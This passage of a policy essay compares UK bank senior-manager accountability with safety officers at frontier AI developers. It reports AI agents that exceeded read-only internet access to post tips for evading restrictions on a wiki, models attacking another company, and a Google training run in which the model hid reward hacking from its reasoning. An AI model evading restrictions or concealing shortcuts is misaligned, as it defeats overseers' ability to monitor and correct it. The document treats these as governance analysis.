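New York came closer to requiring a named person. The RAISE Act, as the legislature first passed it in June 2025, would have made developers designate senior staff responsible for compliance. The governor signed it that December on the condition that lawmakers amend it. The amended version closely follows California's law and instead requires developers to describe their governance practices. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.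 The office overseeing the law will be part of New York's Department of Financial Services, which already supervises banks.

Congress appears not to have passed a federal equivalent. In October 2026, *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) discussed a leaked draft bill by Anthropic that would have overridden much state law. The company's chief executive was still proposing principles for legislation in November. The UK appears to have no law requiring frontier developers to name a safety officer.

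No measure in force requires a developer to give the public or a regulator the name of one person accountable for safety, and none punishes that person for doing the job badly. Executives still have the ordinary duties of company directors and can face fraud charges.

### The seven gaps

The table compares a senior manager at a UK bank with a responsible officer at an AI developer.

| Element | UK senior manager | Responsible officer |
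|---|---|---|
| Outside approval | A regulator approves the person first, though the October 2026 proposals would end this for some roles | None |
| Written scope | A statement of responsibilities, which the regulator holds, and a map of the whole firm | A company policy or job description |
| Statutory duty | Reasonable steps to prevent breaches in their area | None specific to the role |
| Personal sanction | A fine or a ban | Loss of the job, if the employer chooses |
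| Pay at risk | Deferred bonuses that the bank can cut | Whatever the employment contract provides |
| Handover | The bank must take reasonable steps to brief a successor | No requirement |
| Record that follows the person | References normally covering six years | No requirement |

Approval by a regulator would matter most when a safety officer also holds another job at the company. If the safety officer were also the chief science officer, for example, the regulator could ask how they would judge their own research, and could refuse the appointment or require someone else to review the most important decisions. The regulator would need staff with enough expertise to understand the answer, and few governments have many such people.

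The largest practical difference is probably the written scope of the job. Anthropic's policy describes fairly clearly what one officer does. A responsibilities map like a bank's would also show who is responsible for securing the models, who runs the test environments, and who takes over when the officer is away. Without one, a task can lie between two people's jobs and belong to neither, as the testing of the payment software did in the earlier example.

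If OpenAI were a UK bank, a supervisor investigating the attack on Hugging Face could look up which senior manager was responsible for test environments. The supervisor could then ask what that person had done to contain the models, whether anyone had checked the logs, and who would have been told if a model reached the open internet. OpenAI might have clear answers internally, but outsiders could not work out from a public document whom to ask, and that person might have a different job after the reorganisation.

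### Duties, sanctions and pay

A UK senior manager owes a duty that the chief executive can't waive. An AI developer's safety officer who thinks a model is too dangerous can appeal to the company's policy, its values or its board. A bank's chief risk officer can also say, "I could be banned for signing this." Personal liability can therefore strengthen an officer's position in a disagreement with the chief executive, whether or not it makes the officer more careful.

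The difference in sanctions is smaller than it looks because UK regulators rarely punish senior managers for running their part of a bank badly. A responsible officer who let through a model that caused a disaster would probably lose their job and reputation, but this depends on the public finding out what the officer did. The employer may prefer not to publish the relevant emails, which a regulator could demand.

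Pay may encourage the officer to put speed ahead of safety. Many senior staff at AI developers own shares, whose value could rise a great deal if the company releases a better model before its rivals. Rules that defer part of bankers' pay are meant to counter a similar incentive. A developer could make its officer's shares depend on safety, but the California and New York laws and the EU code don't require this.

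### Handover and references

OpenAI has changed its head of preparedness often enough that handovers matter. After Candela stepped down, the company took months to advertise for a successor. The Safety Advisory Group took over the governance, so the work continued, but Scandinaro joined from outside and had to learn what earlier tests had found and which warnings remained open. When Scandinaro moved to other work in July, several people had to take on parts of the job. A UK bank would have had to arrange a proper handover both times.

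References are less of a problem while the field is small, because senior safety researchers tend to know one another. OpenAI could probably find out a lot about a candidate from Anthropic with a few phone calls. But such calls favour well-connected people. Unlike a UK bank, which has to answer reference requests, an AI developer that wants to avoid a dispute has little reason to tell a rival about an officer's mistakes.

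Officers also need to be able to explain why they left. Anthropic promises not to use contracts to stop current or former employees from publicly raising safety concerns about the company. An officer who resigned after losing an argument over a release could therefore explain that publicly, though not necessarily reveal confidential details. This could inform outsiders sooner than a regulatory reference, which goes only to the next employer.

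### The case for voluntary roles

Companies can change a voluntary role quickly. In 2026, Anthropic several times revised its definition of AI that automates research, because the concept was hard to turn into a test. The UK took nine months to bring in even the first, mostly administrative changes to its banking regime. A legal definition of a dangerous model written at that speed could be out of date before it took effect.

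Voluntary roles can also draw on expertise that regulators lack. Most people who know how a model might deceive its testers work for developers or did until recently. The Next Web points out that splitting up a specialist team can even help, because a central safety function can become a place where warnings are recorded but not acted on. Someone who sits beside the engineers may hear about a problem earlier and have a better chance of fixing it.

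The concern that personal liability would discourage candour is a weaker argument, but it has some force. Anthropic published several minor failures to follow its own policy, including the late tests, when no regulator could punish it for them. An officer facing a personal fine might have consulted a lawyer before admitting even minor failures. Bank executives have responded to liability by collecting sign-offs and records, and AI developers could easily do the same.

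According to GovAI, company safety frameworks were a foundation for the laws in California and New York and for the EU's AI Act. Lawmakers adopted the published frameworks but left out the named safety officer.

### The case against relying on them

An employer can rewrite or abolish a voluntary role when it becomes inconvenient. The Next Web counted preparedness as the third safety structure that OpenAI had dismantled, after its superalignment and AGI readiness teams. OpenAI disputes the word "disbanded", but it needed no one's permission to make the change, which came shortly after its models had attacked another company. A bank can also reorganise, but it has to show the regulator who is responsible afterwards.

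Safety officers are most useful when safety would cost the company a great deal, but that is also when they are hardest to support. An officer who depends on the chief executive for the job may be weakest then. Commercial pressure makes this weakness more likely to matter. OpenAI was preparing for a stock market listing when it reorganised, and Anthropic cited competition when it loosened its commitments, though neither fact proves that either company acted in bad faith.

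The safeguards that are hardest for management to remove are outside the officer's role. Anthropic's trust can replace most of the board, and OpenAI made its commitment about the Safety and Security Committee to two attorneys general, who could object if the company went back on it. A responsible officer with direct access to the trustees or the committee could go to them if the chief executive overruled the officer's refusal. But they would need to hear about it before the company released the model, and neither arrangement makes the officer personally answerable for staying silent.

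## Could named safety accountability bind the leaders of AI developers?

A legislature could copy the UK's rules for banks and make every frontier AI developer name the executives responsible for safety. That alone would probably change little, because the banking regimes also rely on conditions that are mostly missing for AI developers. A bank needs a licence, which its regulator can withdraw. Bankers and regulators roughly agree on what careful management involves, and supervisors can find out what goes on inside the bank. Bank executives also have some reason to fear the penalties, which include a ban from the industry.

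| What the regime relies on | UK bank | Frontier AI developer in the UK or US |
|---|---|---|
| A licence to lose | Needs authorisation to take deposits | Needs none to train a model |
| A standard of care | Decades of rules, guidance and cases | Mostly company policies, which change often |
| A supervisor who can find out | Can demand documents and interview staff | Depends heavily on what the company chooses to share |
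| A sanction the person fears | Fines, bans and cuts to deferred pay | No personal penalty specific to the job |
| An industry to be barred from | Regulated jobs across finance | No register of jobs, so nothing to bar anyone from |

### Licences and the option of moving abroad

Regulators have power over individuals as well as banks because a bank that kept a banned executive in charge would risk losing its licence. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, has argued for something similar in AI. In June 2026 he called for mandatory testing and government power to block dangerous models, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026).

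The EU already has part of this power. Under the AI Act, the European Commission can tell a developer to restrict a general-purpose model or withdraw it from the market, and can fine the developer for refusing. But this power works only while the developer wants European customers. It would matter much less for a model the developer used only for its own research.

AI developers can also move their work more easily than banks can. A bank needs British authorisation to take deposits from British households, wherever its head office is, whereas a developer can train a model in one country and sell access to it in another. A developer couldn't move quickly, because large data centres take years to build and many of its engineers wouldn't want to relocate. Still, a law that applied wherever a developer had customers would be harder to escape than one that applied only where it trained its models.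 A UK regime alone would also do little to deter executives in California, who could ignore a British ban with little effect on their lives.

### What a supervisor could find out

A regulator would have few people to supervise. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) puts the number of frontier developers at roughly five. If each named 20 senior managers, the regulator would supervise about 100 people and could interview all of them every year. The firms the PRA supervised in 2020 had about 7,850 senior managers.

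The regulator would also need information from inside the companies. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 472*, describes how outside researchers found about 18,000 posts on an obscure German wiki, apparently by OpenAI's agents. The agents were supposed to have read-only access to the internet, but they found a way to post and used the wiki to share answers and tips for getting past their restrictions. OpenAI seems to have noticed and stopped them. Clark co-founded Anthropic, a competitor, but OpenAI acknowledged the incident after the researchers published their findings, and said it was working on a framework for when and how to share such cases. Senior managers at UK banks must tell regulators anything the regulators would reasonably expect to hear about. Under a similar rule, OpenAI would have had less say over whether to disclose the incident.

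Testing before release would help only if the tester had enough staff and power. The Institute for Security and Technology criticises a US proposal to have a government body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, test every frontier model. The centre couldn't block a release, and a developer could go ahead if the tests ran past a deadline. Naming an executive might improve this arrangement slightly, because that person would have to take responsibility for releasing a model that the government had not finished testing.

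According to *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), Anthropic has invited in outside evaluators with access similar to an employee's. A White House accord encouraged other developers to do the same. These evaluators are probably the closest thing AI has to bank supervisors, since they could see who really makes decisions. But Anthropic made the commitment voluntarily, and the evaluators can't fine or ban anyone for what they find.

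### Penalties for people who own the company

Fines that barely trouble a banker would trouble an AI company's founder even less. The PRA started its calculation of Carlos Abarca's fine at 15% of his relevant annual income. For a founder with a salary of £300,000 and shares worth £5 billion, the same percentage would be £45,000, assuming the regulator ignored any rise in the value of shares the founder already held. That is less than half of Abarca's starting figure, although the founder would be thousands of times richer.

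A larger fine wouldn't help much. Jes Staley's £1.1 million fine would be 0.02% of the value of the founder's shares. If releasing a model on time raised the share price by 5%, the founder would gain £250 million. To deter a founder with that much to gain, a regulator would have to base fines on the person's holdings, or make founders lock up some of their shares and forfeit them after a serious failure.

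A ban looks more promising, because many leaders of AI companies believe they are building one of the most important technologies in history, and being shut out of that might hurt them more than losing money. But a founder who could no longer be chief executive might still control the board through their shareholder votes. UK bank regulators deal with this partly by vetting anyone who wants to buy 10% or more of a bank. A ban in AI would similarly have to restrict control of the company as well as employment.

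The ban would also have to define the industry. If it covered only frontier developers, the founder could start a smaller company, invest in a rival or advise a foreign laboratory. If it covered all work on AI, it would rule out a large and growing share of skilled jobs, and courts might well find that excessive.

### How much must a manager understand?

The missing standard of care may be the hardest of these problems, and UK banks are already working on a version of it. Their senior managers are accountable for AI systems they cannot fully explain. In a 2024 survey by the Bank of England and the FCA, three quarters of firms said they used AI, and 46% said they only partly understood the systems they used, largely because other companies had built them.

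The FCA holds the person who runs a part of the business responsible for the AI used there, and has not created a separate senior manager role for AI. The House of Commons Treasury Committee, which reported on 20 January 2026, thought firms needed more help. Its inquiry found significant use of AI, particularly at insurers and international banks, according to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard. The committee wanted the FCA to publish guidance by the end of 2026, including on how much senior managers need to understand the AI systems they oversee, as reported in Insurance Journal's *Britain Needs ‘AI Stress Tests’ for Financial Services, Lawmakers Say* (2026).

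The FCA had argued that its existing rules were flexible enough to cover AI, according to Linklaters' *FCA set deadline for giving UK firms more AI guidance*. On 16 April the committee published responses from the Treasury, the Bank of England and the FCA, as Regulation Tomorrow's *TSC publishes regulator responses to its report on AI in financial services* (2026) reports. The FCA has also commissioned the Mills Review, led by Sheldon Mills, to examine how AI could change retail finance in the longer term and how regulators may need to adapt.

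Existing cases suggest that a manager could oversee an AI system, at least in part, without understanding every calculation inside it. Abarca's mistake was to rely on an assurance without examining the basis for it, and a manager could avoid that mistake without such detailed knowledge. Suppose a bank buys an AI system that decides which customers can have a loan. Neither the chief risk officer nor the supplier can trace how it reaches each decision. But the chief risk officer can ask how often it refuses people who would have repaid, whether it treats some groups of customers worse than others, and who will notice if it starts to behave differently after an update. The bank can also keep a way of making decisions without the system.

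The same approach would work for some decisions at an AI developer. An executive who approves a release should know which tests the model passed, what those tests could have missed and whether the model showed signs of detecting that it was being tested. But a bank usually adopts a system that other firms have already used, so it can learn from their experience, whereas a frontier developer may be the first to see a new kind of failure. A regulator could fairly expect the developer's executives to look for known dangers and respond quickly to new ones, but not to have predicted everything.

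According to HFW's *AI in financial services*, the committee also wanted the Treasury to designate major AI and cloud providers as "critical third parties", meaning suppliers whose failure could threaten the financial system. Financial regulators could then, without a new law, oversee the services these companies sell to banks. That oversight would not cover the training of the developers' models or bring their executives under the senior managers regime.

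### Google's training accident

Many AI models write out their reasoning before they answer, which helps developers notice when a model is cheating. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) gives Google's account of a training run in which a mistake undermined this. The run penalized the model for taking shortcuts, such as passing a test without solving the problem the test was meant to check, but Google accidentally applied the penalty to the model's written reasoning as well. A model can avoid such a penalty by giving up shortcuts or just by no longer mentioning them.

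Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes results from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), a longer safety report. Words associated with cheating became 61% less common in the model's reasoning, so anyone who judged the model by its reasoning would have thought it was improving. But signs of shortcuts in its solutions rose by 26%, and the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. If those signs are a good measure of how often the model cheated, the number of unmentioned shortcuts roughly quadrupled.

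In a comparable run where the grader could not see the model's reasoning, mentions of cheating stayed roughly constant. This suggests that the penalty caused the change. The faulty run was small, and Google did not use it to make any of its products.

Several people could have been responsible for preventing the mistake. The head of training would oversee the software that grades the model, while the head of monitoring would rely on the model's reasoning being honest. Each might assume that the other had checked what the grader could see. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) focuses on dangerous capability levels and reducing the risks from them, so it might not catch a grading fault in one small run. A sensible allocation would make the head of training responsible for keeping the reasoning away from the grader, and the head of monitoring responsible for testing that this had worked.

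A similar fault at Anthropic gives a better idea of what reasonable steps would have been. In the post *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, the AI safety group Redwood Research discusses an error that exposed Claude Mythos Preview's reasoning to the grader in about 8% of training episodes. The error also affected two earlier models, one of which had already had a separate, much smaller fault of the same kind. Redwood Research speculates that many teams were building training tasks and that nobody was directly responsible for making sure all of them avoided the mistake.

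The check would have taken little time. Redwood Research suggests looking at 100 random examples of what the grader received. With a fault in 8% of episodes, the chance that none of the 100 would show it is 0.92 to the power of 100, or about 1 in 4,000. The earlier fault affected fewer than 1 in 10,000 episodes, so the same check would have had less than a 1% chance of finding it. For faults that rare, engineers could change the reasoning in some examples and see whether the score changed. Redwood Research estimates that a fairly reliable process would have taken one person a couple of weeks.

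These estimates are guesses by outsiders who already knew what had gone wrong. One commenter also doubted that the exposure had any effect on tasks where the grader checked only whether the answer was right. But the estimates are low enough that an executive whose job included this check would have had little excuse for skipping it, at least after the first incident.

Under a UK-style test, Google's executive would probably not have been held liable, because the fault affected a small run and the company found it and studied its effects. A case over Anthropic's errors would have been somewhat stronger, because a manager who knew about one fault would have had a reason to look for others before training the next model. The manager could reply that Anthropic did not rely heavily on written reasoning to show that its models were safe, a point Redwood Research acknowledges.

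Naming an owner would therefore probably have helped to prevent the mistake, since the check took little effort and was easy to leave to someone else. Its effect on disclosure is more worrying. Google published figures that made its own training look careless, and other developers can learn from them. A named executive who faced a fine might have preferred to keep the figures private. As with culture reviews, a law could reduce this problem by punishing executives only for hiding a known fault or failing to fix it.

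### What aviation does differently

Airlines have to name responsible people too. Under EU and UK rules, an airline must appoint an accountable manager with the authority to ensure it can fund all its operations and carry them out to the required standard. US rules require an accountable executive who controls the airline's money and staff. Other named managers run areas such as flight operations and training.

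The link between responsibility and control over money would be worth copying. An AI developer's accountable manager would have to be the chief executive, or someone else who could pay for another month of testing and delay a release to make time for it. OpenAI's head of preparedness would probably not have qualified, because that person led technical work on severe risks but did not make the final decision on releases. This requirement would make it harder for a company to give the responsibility to someone with an impressive title and little power.

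Aviation also treats reporting differently from banking. Official accident investigators look for causes and do not assign blame. EU law protects staff who report their own mistakes, except in cases such as wilful misconduct or very serious negligence. Under a similar rule, an engineer at an AI developer could report a faulty grader without risking their job, and the accountable manager would be penalised only for ignoring the report. Bank executives have more reason to fear admitting mistakes, because the regulator they report to can also fine them.

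An aviation regulator can ground an airline by suspending its certificate, and an airline can't hide a crash. But an AI model that silently takes shortcuts may leave no evidence that anyone would think to look for.

AI developers also resemble aircraft manufacturers more than airlines, because they design the product. Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. US prosecutors charged only one individual, a former chief technical pilot, and a jury acquitted him. Boeing's former chief executive, Dennis Muilenburg, paid $1 million to settle a regulator's claim that he had misled investors, without admitting the claim. At the time, US rules did not require manufacturers to have an accountable executive. This looks much like the pattern in UK banking, where senior people are more likely to be penalised for what they said than for how they managed.

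### Proposals and objections

No government appears to have proposed a full senior managers regime for AI developers, but some proposals include parts of one. California's SB 1047, a 2024 bill on frontier AI, would have required developers to put senior staff in charge of compliance. An early version also required them to certify their compliance under penalty of perjury. Opponents warned that founders could go to prison over honest mistakes. Scott Wiener, the state senator behind the bill, answered that perjury requires a deliberate lie. Lawmakers removed the penalty anyway, and the governor vetoed the bill.

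Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns on AI risk, proposed in his 2025 essay *Keep the Future Human* that executives and directors at companies building the most dangerous systems should be personally liable for gross negligence or wilful misconduct. Fewer people would be liable than under the reasonable-steps test, which also covers ordinary carelessness, but the penalties could be much harsher.

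The UK has already passed a narrow version of named accountability for other technology companies. Under the Online Safety Act 2023, the communications regulator, Ofcom, can require an online service to name a senior manager responsible for answering its information request. That manager can be prosecuted if the company fails to comply and they did not take all reasonable steps to prevent the failure. This duty is probably the easiest part of the banking regime to apply to AI, because a regulator can enforce honest and prompt answers without an agreed standard for safe models.

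The five principles in Amodei's November outline for US legislation are risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, "speed limits" on AI that builds its successors, and pacing the frontier. None is individual accountability, even though Amodei writes that the risks of AI depend heavily on "the choices made by the people who build ...". A chief executive would be unlikely to volunteer for personal liability, so its omission is little evidence of whether it would work.

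Named executives could make some of these principles easier to enforce. Anthropic already follows a 14-day version of the speed limit, according to Parekh (2026) in the newsletter *AI*. If the law required such a wait, a regulator would want to know that nobody had used the new model to build the next one during that time. One executive could certify this and answer for a false statement, much as SB 1047 originally proposed.

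David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning it would serve the companies it was supposed to control. Established developers can afford to comply with rules that would burden a smaller rival. A regime limited to the five or so frontier developers would largely avoid this problem, since most start-ups would not have to draw up a responsibilities map. But a company trying to join them would still have to meet the same requirements with fewer staff.

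The objection is stronger against requiring a regulator to approve each executive. The regulator would probably need to hire people from the leading developers, who might then judge their former competitors. A government could also use the approval power to remove a chief executive who had criticised it. Banking faces the same danger in principle, but AI companies are fewer and more politically prominent, so a single refusal could decide who leads a large part of the industry.

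*Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) reports that Amodei's proposals were received coolly outside Anthropic. Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January 2027 and could pass a bill on AI, though *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) expects the White House may not welcome it. If Democrats wanted the bill to make named executives accountable for safety, they could let developers appoint those executives and notify a regulator, as the UK now proposes for some bank roles. The regulator could still ban someone later for cause, subject to appeal in court. This arrangement would give a government less scope to choose who runs an AI company than advance approval would.
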